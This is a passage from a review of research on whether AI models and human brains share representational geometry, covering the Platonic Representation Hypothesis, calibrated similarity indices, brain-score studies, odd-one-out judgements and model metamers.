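Brains are harder to assess. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours economical brains because neurons use a lot of energy. They may be right, but brains also have to keep working as they lose cells, which is a reason to have spares. Even a perfectly economical brain might not look economical in the data, because electrodes record more neurons of some kinds and in some places than others. *Contravariance Theory* notes that this uneven sampling affects RSA in the same way as extra copies of units. A low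 score between a network and a brain could therefore result from where the electrodes were placed.

The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task, but a person recognises objects in order to eat, avoid or talk about them, while an image classifier only has to name them. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their result from the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which concerns convergence between networks trained on different tasks. Contravariance doesn't explain that convergence, and Yamins and Nayebi regard the evidence for it as mostly empirical.

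How strongly a geometric mismatch counts against shared function therefore depends on which systems are being compared. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same hard task with a penalty on large weights, should have similar geometries if they compute the same function, so a low similarity score would be fairly good evidence that they don't. When a large network is compared with a small sample of neurons, a low score is likely whether or not the two systems compute the same function.

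## Comparisons between AI models

Networks that compute the same function can have almost any internal geometry, so we have to measure trained networks to find out how alike they are. Most of the recent measurements were made in response to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. The hypothesis treats photographs and texts as shadows, and holds that a network that learns enough from either should recover the structure behind both.

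### What Huh and colleagues measured

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training images. It grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could solve, then measured mutual nearest neighbours within each group, meaning how often two models represented the same photographs of places as most similar to a given one. Models that solved many tasks mostly had the same neighbours for each photograph, while weak models differed from one another.

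The better-known experiment compares vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, using mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$. The match between a language model's internal geometry and that of the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

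To interpret 0.16, one needs the null baseline, the score that unrelated systems would get. If the two systems are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours in one system has a chance of $k/(n-1)$ of being among the $k$ neighbours in the other, because there are $n-1$ other inputs to choose from. The expected score is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{10}{1023}\approx 0.01$$

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times what chance would produce. It means that the two models share, on average, 1.6 of the ten neighbours.

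### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of this convergence. A model that has to do many tasks on a lot of data has fewer possible solutions, which is the contravariance principle. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions. The preceding section's results suggest that simplicity matters most, since a hard task alone doesn't determine a network's geometry.

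They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world, which consists of a series of events. Each kind of data records every event in its own way, without losing anything or confusing two events. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the inner product of its states for two observations $a$ and $b$ approaches

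$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4. Since each kind of data records every event exactly once, the probabilities are the same in pictures as in text, and both learners end up with the same inner products, apart from the constant. Their distances are then the same too.

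Real pictures and captions don't meet this condition. A caption omits most of what is in a picture, and a picture can't easily convey some things that words can, such as a belief in freedom of speech (an example from Huh and colleagues). They expect the amount of information the two kinds of data share to limit agreement, and they found that longer captions increased agreement. The argument therefore explains why vision and language models should agree somewhat, but not how much.

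### Matching without a supplied pairing

All these scores rely on people to match captions with pictures. Some researchers have tried to recover the matches from the geometry, which is a harder test.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested more than thirty vision models and 27 language models. For each of ten categories, such as cats and trucks, they averaged a vision model's states for many pictures and a language model's states for several descriptions, which gave one point per category in each model. They then hid the correct pairing, tried every way of pairing the two sets of points, and kept the one that fitted best, as Raizada and Connolly had done with brain recordings. Most vision models did better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The best, DINOv2, which learned from images without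 labels, got 80 per cent of the categories right on one dataset and 100 per cent on another.

This is more informative than a high RSA score, because RSA can be high when two models share only a coarse distinction. Six of the ten categories are animals and four are vehicles. Suppose two models separate animals from vehicles but place all animals equally far from one another, and likewise all vehicles. Their distance matrices could be identical, giving an RSA score of 1. But any assignment that pairs animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles would then fit equally well. There are $6!\times4!=17{,}280$ such assignments, and on average they match only two categories correctly. To get all ten right, the models also have to agree on finer relations, such as whether a horse is closer to a deer than to a frog.

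The result is also very unlikely to be an accident. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 assignments, and only 46 of them get eight or more categories right, so unrelated geometries would do this well about once in 79,000 attempts. (The 80 per cent is the best result from many combinations of models, so the real odds are less extreme.)

The researchers supplied the ten categories and used human labels to decide which pictures to average, so the matching was not entirely blind. When they let an algorithm group the pictures instead, the best combination of models classified 51 per cent of the pictures correctly. They also tried larger sets of categories, but only ones on which the two models were already known to agree, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. These tests show that some large sets of categories can be matched, but not that a typical large set can.

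Some of the agreement may not come from learning. In a preliminary check by Schnaus and colleagues, agreement fell steadily as they scrambled more of the correct pairs. The same happened with untrained networks, presumably because similar inputs produce similar states in almost any network. Usama and Chang have used untrained models as a baseline for this reason, as the section on interventions describes.

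*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without training on embeddings of the same text from both. An embedding here is a vector that represents a whole text. Vec2vec maps each model's embeddings into a common space and from there into the other model's space. The table gives the results for one pair of models. For each translated embedding, the test ranks 8,192 candidate embeddings from the target model by how close they are to it.

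| Method | Average cosine with the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport (an older matching method) | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

The last two methods have similar average cosine similarities, although one almost always finds the right text and the other almost never does. Average similarity can be high because of features that all the texts share, but finding the right text requires a match on the features that distinguish it from the others.

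This is the strongest evidence of shared structure between AI models, but it comes from two text models tested on the kind of text the translator was trained on. Vision and language models have so far passed only much smaller tests.

### Scores that rise with the size of the model

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the internal representations of AI models are becoming more alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić show that some similarity indices would rise with model size even if the models had nothing in common.

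One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. If two systems respond to $n$ inputs with independent random numbers in $d$ units each, one might expect a CKA score near zero. But with few inputs and many units, there is so much room for accidental correlation that the expected score is approximately

$$\frac{d}{n-1+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.16 for 192 units, 0.50 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Real networks have lower baselines than these because their activity varies mostly along a few directions, but the baseline still tends to be higher in wider networks. The baseline for mutual nearest neighbours is 0.01 at any width.

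Depth, the number of layers, has a similar effect. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score that will occur by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a shuffling test:

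1. Compute the index for every pair of layers, and record the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that pictures go with the wrong captions. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Compute the highest score again, and repeat with many different shuffles.
4. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. Report the calibrated score, $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

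With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and a perfect score stays at 1. Step 3 repeats the search over layers for every shuffle, so the threshold accounts for the advantage deeper models get from having more pairs of layers.

They applied the test to all 204 pairings of 17 vision models with 12 language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. For each index, they then calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

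| Index | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models are converging on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie close to which, but find little evidence that the overall layout is converging. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations among things. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

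The correction is clearly needed, but it weakens the original hypothesis less than it may seem to. Huh and colleagues based their case mainly on mutual nearest neighbours, which the correction does not change, and a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. However, the test only measures whether two models agree more than they would with mismatched captions, so two models that could only separate animals from vehicles would pass.

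### How near a neighbour has to be

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) objects that 1,024 pictures are too few for a test based on nearest neighbours. If a collection contains only a few cars, they will be each other's neighbours in both models because nothing else is closer. With millions of pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model its caption might be nearest to one about the same make.

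One study kept the 1,024 original pictures as queries and enlarged the collection in which the models looked for neighbours. With ten neighbours per query, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. Agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours was instead set at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew. The study concludes that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

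Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly a matter of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own test, so the two groups disagree less about the facts than about what should count as convergence. When Shi and colleagues increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, agreement hardly fell between copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights, so fine agreement is possible. Vision and language models don't have it, since agreement between them fell by about nine tenths.

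Poor captions don't seem to be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, RSA between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of what two good vision models reach with each other. However, some of their results fit poorly with the idea that only coarse structure is shared. The figure was 77 to 85 per cent among pictures of the same category and about 84 per cent among the averages of different categories. If the models agreed only about categories, one would expect the within-category figure to be much lower.

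They also tested newer language models. The upward trend partly continues when the models are measured by how well they predict text, but it levels off when they are measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The vision model was the same throughout, so it may be limiting the score, although larger versions of it gave the same result.

### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the shuffling test. The highest raw score comes from the best-matching pair of layers, but the threshold comes from the pair that scores highest after shuffling, which is often a different pair. A larger model may contain one layer whose activity spreads over many directions. This layer raises the threshold for the whole model, even if the best match is in other layers.

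If the best score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.60 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.33. The large model then appears to agree less, even though its best-matching layers may agree more.

Something like this happens in real models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA score in four families of language models.

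| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score, but in Pythia it grew more slowly. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the raw trend in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

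The shuffling test remains a valid way to find out whether a best score could be an accident. But the size of the calibrated score seems to be a poor measure of whether agreement is growing, which is how it was used to support the Aristotelian hypothesis. The new results don't establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trends also depend on a minor step in preparing the data, Huh and colleagues' clipping of extreme activations before comparing models. Without the clipping, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. So in at least one family, the previously accepted local trend is no more secure than the global one.

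### Relations, distances and directions

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that comparing CKA with nearest-neighbour measures mixes up two differences. CKA is global and uses the sizes of distances, while nearest-neighbour measures are local and use only which items are closest. To separate these differences, they needed a global index that ignores the sizes of distances.

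They chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In system A from the opening section, the tree links dog to wolf and wolf to car. In system C, it links dog to car and car to wolf. The trees share one of their two links, so the score is 0.5. In all of the same 204 pairs of models, the trees overlapped more than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with the models' ability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge globally as well as locally, but on relations rather than distances.

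The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise swapping in that link would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models share. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours. The remaining links, which join one cluster to another, agree more often than chance, but there is no clear evidence that their agreement grows with model size.

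The evidence about distances depends on how closely they have to match. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{t}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the two models' distances, adjusted for overall scale, and $t$ sets the tolerance. At $t=0.01$, only 5 or 6 per cent of the original agreement was left. But this setting is very strict, because two distances that differ by 10 per cent get a weight of less than 0.0001. At $t=0.1$, where the same difference gets a weight of 0.39, between 35 and 39 per cent was left. This suggests that the distances typically differ by something like 10 to 20 per cent, which many people would call rough agreement. (It may not be impressive, since distances in spaces with many dimensions often vary little to begin with.) A better reason to doubt that distances converge is that agreement rose less with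 ability as the tolerance became stricter.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare directions instead. They rotate two models' spaces into alignment, then test whether the step from "cat" to "dog" points the same way in both. Among 44 models, the average cosine between corresponding steps was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for pairs with one of each. It was close to zero for untrained networks, so the agreement comes from learning.

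These figures are compatible with a mismatch in distances. Before comparing the models, Shang and colleagues rescaled each space so that activity varied equally in every direction, which removes differences that CKA and RSA would count. They also used paired examples to find the rotation. Their method is closer to linear prediction than to a comparison of raw geometry, and their result supports the idea that models share many distinctions but weight them differently.

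Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model in which each thing has a small number of attributes, and a network's state for it is roughly the sum of one vector per attribute. A thing has the same attributes in every network, but the weight of each attribute varies. Things that share many attributes will then be neighbours in any good network, while the distances between less similar things depend on the weights. This would explain why neighbours match better across networks than distances do. In support of the model, Bangachev et al. broke down each network state into a few active features, and these features often matched better across networks than the original states did.

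### How much comes from shared training data

People often explain the agreement by saying that all these models learned from the same internet. This could mean that they learned from the same documents, or only that their data came from the same kind of source.

Two text models may have similar geometry because they were trained on the same documents, and none of these experiments rules that out. Shared training examples can't explain similarity between a language model and a vision model trained only on images, because the two have none in common. Training on data that links words to pictures does increase agreement. Huh and colleagues found higher agreement with language models for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with captions, and the agreement fell after further training on image labels alone. But vision models trained without captions still agree with language models well above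 chance.

Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as the error of an average does with more measurements. This shows that the amount of data matters, but two models trained on entirely different English books should show the same pattern.

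The common human source that Ramidi and Scharp point to explains more of the similarity between models. Koepke and colleagues think models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to match on broad categories, which is most of what vision and language models have been shown to share. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may prefer designs that produce human-like results. None of these studies includes models trained on data that people didn't select, such as recordings from sensors left running in places of no particular interest. Such models would be needed to tell whether models are converging on reality or on human records of it.

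### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence partly supports the claim of "same relations". Models of the same kind match well, even on close neighbours. Vision and language models match on broad categories and some finer relations, but much less on the nearest neighbours in a large collection.

The claim that different models encode the same information has good support only for text models, and even there the support is incomplete. Picking one text out of 8,192 takes 13 bits, far less than an embedding can hold. A cosine of 0.80 also means that about a third of the correct embedding (measured by squared length) is missing from the translation. For vision and language models the claim is probably false, because a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture.

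A match between a vision model and a language model makes a shared concept more likely than a match between two vision models does. Two vision models might both put dogs near wolves because they detect fur. A language model trained only on text doesn't process images, so if it also puts dogs near wolves, it can't be relying on the same visual cue as a vision model. Something about dogs and wolves must affect both how they look and how people write about them. Each model could still be using a cue of its own, however, and Landau and Keren object that the match leaves open what the models' states are about.

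The experiments provide almost no evidence about whether models share goals. They compare models' internal states for pictures, words and sentences, and none of them tests what a model would do to achieve an outcome.

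## Comparisons between AI models and human brains or judgements

Even when two AI models have similar geometry, it can be unclear whether either has any concepts. It is clearer that people do, since someone who can recognise, think about and talk about dogs has the concept of a dog on almost any theory. Researchers therefore also compare models with human brains and with people's judgements of which things are alike.

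### Two ways to compare a model with a person

Most studies that compare networks with brains use linear prediction. Researchers show a person in a scanner thousands of pictures, feed the same pictures to a network, and fit separate weights to predict the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from the network's activations. Many call the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures the brain score. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language models, 22 of which used this method. Public benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank vision models in much the same way.

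The other design uses RSA to compare a brain region with a network layer. It usually involves no fitting, so researchers don't weight some of the network's units more than others to improve its score.

A distance matrix can also come from human judgements. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the car from a dog, a wolf and a car has implied that the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, give the usual formula for turning similarities into choices:

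$$P(a\text{ is the odd one out})=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

Here $S_{bc}$ is the inner product of the states for $b$ and $c$, and $T$ sets how random the choices are. With the states of system A from the opening section and $T=1$, the car is chosen as the odd one out 73 per cent of the time. To get a geometry from human answers, researchers look for the vectors that make those answers most likely under this formula.

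### What a brain scan leaves out

Most of the brain results below come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, in a scanner with an unusually strong magnet. Even with that magnet, the voxels are 1.8 millimetres wide, and each contains many thousands of neurons. Schütt points out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that a voxel averages the activity in its neighbourhood. Suppose one neuron responds only to dogs and the neuron beside it responds only to wolves, and equally strongly. A voxel containing just these two neurons would respond identically to both animals, so the scan would show zero distance between dog and wolf even though the neurons distinguish them.

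Responses also vary from one viewing to the next. The noise ceiling is the best score that a perfect model could get despite this variation. If differences between pictures produce a variance of $\sigma_s^2$, a single viewing adds noise with a variance of $\sigma_n^2$, and researchers average over $k$ viewings, the highest possible share of explained variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/k}$$

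When signal and noise are equally strong, the ceiling is 50 per cent of the variance for one viewing and 75 per cent for three. A model that explains 45 per cent of the variance after three viewings has reached 60 per cent of the ceiling. This correction avoids penalising the model for noise, but it covers only the signal that reached the scanner. A model could reach 100 per cent of the ceiling and still miss distinctions lost to averaging within voxels.

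Researchers also have to choose which brain region to compare with the model. The strongest matches with vision models are in visual cortex, which responds to what a person is looking at. A good match there doesn't show how much of a person's concept of a dog depends on that region.

### Captions and visual cortex

Text alone can predict brain responses to pictures. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, took five human-written captions for each photograph in the Natural Scenes Dataset and ran them through MPNet, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. The people in the scanner saw only the photographs, but both RSA and linear prediction showed that the vectors matched activity across much of high-level visual cortex. The predictions correlated with a person's responses almost as well as the average response of the other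 seven people did.

The fitted weights also predicted activity for new sentences, in areas that respond to faces and bodies for sentences about people, and in areas that respond to places for sentences about landscapes. In the opposite direction, Doerig and colleagues predicted a caption's vector from brain activity, looked up the nearest of 3.1 million captions, and often got a good description of the picture.

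Doerig and colleagues also found that vectors for whole captions matched the brain better than vectors for lists of the objects in the picture, the caption's verbs alone, or the average of its separate words. Word order mattered little, since the vector for a scrambled caption correlated at 0.91 with the original. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* reports that, across language models, the match at the first layer, before a model has done much to combine the words, almost perfectly predicted how good the match would eventually become ($r=0.97$). The match did improve in later layers, which is compatible with Doerig and colleagues' finding that combining words helps. But most of what captions and visual cortex share seems to be which things are in the scene and what usually goes with them.

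Some features of the study's design make a match more likely. Developers had trained MPNet to give similar vectors to different captions of the same picture, using captions from the same collection as the study's photographs. The people in the scanner were trying to remember whether they had seen each picture before, and Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may have been describing the pictures to themselves.

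*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that machine-written captions, like human ones, predict activity in high-level visual areas, with significant results for at least 90 per cent of voxels. Image features predicted these areas in a very similar pattern. The match is therefore poor evidence that visual cortex uses a language-like code, since an image-based code would do about as well. A more likely explanation is that pictures and descriptions reflect the same regularities, such as surfboards tending to appear near waves.

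Doerig and colleagues also trained a vision network to produce the caption vectors from pictures. In RSA, it matched the brain better than the same network trained to name object categories. It also matched better than nearly all of 13 well-known vision models, although it had learned from only 48,000 images and most of those models from over a million. It even matched better than the caption vectors themselves, which suggests that visual cortex keeps information that captions leave out. So even a good match between a language model and the brain doesn't support the claim that they contain the same information.

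### Whether better models are more brain-like

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with the same brain recordings, using CKA. Models that did better on standard tests also matched the brain better. The correlation between test performance and brain match was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. (These numbers describe the trend across models. A correlation of 0.89 doesn't mean that any model's geometry is 89 per cent like a brain's.)

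Part of the trend may come from CKA itself, which tends to rise with the number of units even when two systems are unrelated, as the preceding section explained. More capable language models are usually wider. The ranking of language models was also nearly identical for every person, with correlations of 0.997 or more. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of universal principles of computation, but the rankings would also agree if they depended mainly on a property of the models, such as width, and hardly at all on the brain.

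A control described in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues shows that this worry is reasonable. Lin and colleagues compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same shape, and counted only the predictive power that training added. The advantage of larger models shrank, and in some cases reversed. Other studies in the review found that the brain score grows with model size, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend. The trend in raw scores is therefore fairly well established, but it is unclear how much of it reflects what the models have learned.

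Shen and colleagues also followed models through training and found that the models' similarity to the brain rose before their test performance. They suggest that brain-like geometry may be a necessary step towards ability. This order is weak evidence for that, because a model can learn a lot of useful structure while its score on a hard test is still near chance.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, connect the brain results with convergence among AI models. They measured three things for vision networks:

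- how well a network's activations predict brain responses
- how well they predict, and can be predicted from, the activations of the most accurate network
- how accurately the network classifies images

All three rose together. In high-level visual areas, the median network scored up to about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling. That is good, but it leaves about 40 per cent of the predictable variance unexplained, even with weights fitted for every voxel.

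Yu and colleagues trace the pattern to local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's states vary within a small neighbourhood. If $T_j$ is the distance from a state to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, they estimate this number from $K$ neighbours as

$$\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The formula works because most of a high-dimensional neighbourhood's volume lies near its edge. In two dimensions, a quarter of evenly spread neighbours lie within half the distance to the farthest one, but in ten dimensions fewer than one in a thousand do. Networks with a lower local dimension classified images better and matched both the brain and the best network more closely.

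The result is only correlational, and larger networks with more training data tended to do well on every measure. If it holds up, a network's match to the brain is less informative than it first appears. Any network that sorts photographs efficiently would match both the brain and other good networks, so finding that a network resembles visual cortex adds less if we already know that it resembles the best classifiers.

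### Which object is the odd one out?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared models' judgements with people's. An earlier project had collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 everyday objects. Du and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision, which received pictures. Both models are now several generations old. From each set of answers, they derived 66 dimensions and scored every object on each. Most dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

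The human data also gave 66 dimensions. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. With 1,854 objects, that is far too many to be due to chance. But two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variance, so this is a low threshold for calling them the same.

Du and colleagues also report that the dimensions predict Gemini's choices at 85.9 per cent of the noise ceiling. This figure measures how well 66 numbers per object summarise Gemini's own answers, not how well Gemini agrees with people. It also overstates how good the summary is, because random guessing would get a third of the answers right. The figure falls to about 74 per cent if we count only the improvement over guessing.

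The most useful evidence on internal geometry comes from a side experiment by Du and colleagues with two open models. For each model, they built one similarity matrix for 48 objects from its answers and another from its activations, then correlated both with the human matrix.

| Model | Answers with own activations | Answers with people | Activations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
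| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Qwen2-VL's answers are fairly similar to people's, but its activations are arranged much less like human judgements, and its answers don't follow its activations closely. The 66 dimensions come from answers, so they are a weak guide to the geometry inside a model. The model may work out its answers in a way that plain distances between activations don't capture, or Du and colleagues may have measured the wrong activations. In either case, a person who saw only the activations would underestimate how closely the model's similarity judgements can match people's.

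Studies that start from activations find a moderate match. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the internal states of LLaMA3-70B predicted people's odd-one-out choices, but less accurately than the ceiling of about 68 per cent set by disagreement among people. The predictions were worst on dimensions that depend on how things look. Du and colleagues found a similar difference in the models' choices. Where people might choose by redness, ChatGPT relied on what objects are for, such as protection, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini had a dimension for red or black. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern for about 4,400 words. The models' ratings resembled people's except on features that involve the senses or movement.

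These differences show that the models' conceptions differ systematically from people's, which an overall score would hide. They don't show that the models lack the concepts, since a person blind from birth can have the concept of a tomato.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 models 35,000 questions each about the similarity of 128 objects. Models trained to follow instructions matched people's answers significantly better than models without that training, while the number of parameters mattered little. Instruction training could change how a model represents objects, but models without it may also just be bad at answering questions in the required form. Because the test uses only answers, its results can't show which explanation is right.

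### A flexible fit and a mistaken source

The choice of method can change how similar to humans a model appears. Du and colleagues used their 66 dimensions to predict the brain recordings and compared the two models' dimensions with those from human judgements.

| Source of the dimensions | RSA, relative to human dimensions | Linear prediction, relative to human dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | about 85% | nearly 100% |
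| ChatGPT-3.5 | about 60% | 90% |

Fitting weights removes most of the difference between ChatGPT and people. The fitting can be seen as correcting for unimportant differences in emphasis or as hiding real differences.

Avitan and Golan tested whether fitting still allows researchers to identify the right model. They used the odd-one-out task and 20 vision networks:

1. Fit a linear transformation of each network's states so that it predicts the human choices as well as possible.
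2. Pick one fitted network as the source, and let it generate artificial choices with as much random variation as human ones.
3. Fit all 20 networks from scratch to the artificial choices.
4. Check whether the source predicts held-out choices best.

The source ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices for fitting, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, because a version of CLIP often ranked first when another network was the source. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. In a larger set of 30 networks, even the type of training (labels, images alone, or images with text) was identified correctly only 74 per cent of the time.

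Fitting moves every network's distances towards the human ones. Networks that start far away move the most, and other networks can then match them easily. Methods that allow less fitting, or none, identify the source more reliably but predict human choices less well.

Despite these results, a win can still be strong evidence that a network is the source. If the source wins 80 per cent of the time and the other 19 networks share the remaining wins equally, a win is 76 times as likely for the source as for any other network. At 50 per cent, it is 19 times as likely. The ratio is much lower for a network like CLIP, which often wins when it isn't the source. The larger problem is that these ratios assume the source is among the candidates. When researchers fit networks to real people, none of the networks is the source, and the winner may just be the most adaptable. Avitan and Golan tested only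 choices, and they caution that the problem could be better or worse for brain recordings.

### Inputs that a model can't tell apart

Held-out photographs test whether a match extends to new pictures of the same kind. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues used a harder test based on model metamers. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound, though the two may look or sound nothing alike. The researchers made each one by starting with noise and adjusting it step by step until the activations matched.

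A model metamer is an image generated to produce nearly the same activations in one layer of a network as a natural image does. When the matched layer was late in the network, people often couldn't recognise the metamer at all. An image that looked like static to them could produce nearly the same activations in that layer as a photograph of a dog. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so each network seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. Changes to training made the metamers more recognisable but didn't make them all recognisable.

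Feather and colleagues also found that a network's score on brain benchmarks poorly predicted whether people could recognise its metamers. This is unsurprising, because standard sets of photographs contain no metamers. Adding one to a set of 1,000 photographs would add only 1,000 distances to about 500,000, so it would hardly affect the RSA result.

Metamers are more direct evidence against a shared concept than a low similarity score is, because a network that treats static as a dog can't reliably tell dogs from other things. People also make mistakes, as with the dimly lit horse, so one kind of error doesn't prove that a system lacks the concept. But a person can correct the mistake by looking again in better light, whereas the network's later layers receive nearly the same activations for the static as for the picture of a dog, so they have almost no information to correct it with.

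### What RSA can show about the brain

In a 2021 paper on brain imaging, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives neuroscientists a real but limited view of the large-scale structure of neural representation. She treated patterns across voxels, the small volumes measured in a brain scan, as proxies for what physically carries the representations, because the brain represents things with neurons, not voxels. She also argued that claims about what the brain represents should be provisional.

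Grujičić is more sceptical, because the choice of distance can decide which mechanism RSA supports. Her best example is a study of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Ramírez and colleagues showed people faces turned to five angles and compared two hypotheses: that each neuron responds most to a single angle, and that neurons respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees to the left and right. The first hypothesis fit the data better with correlation distance, but the two fit equally well with Euclidean distance.

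The two distances disagree because correlation distance subtracts each pattern's average, and so ignores whether a region as a whole responds more to one face than to another, while Euclidean distance counts that difference. So choosing between them means assuming something about what later parts of the brain respond to.

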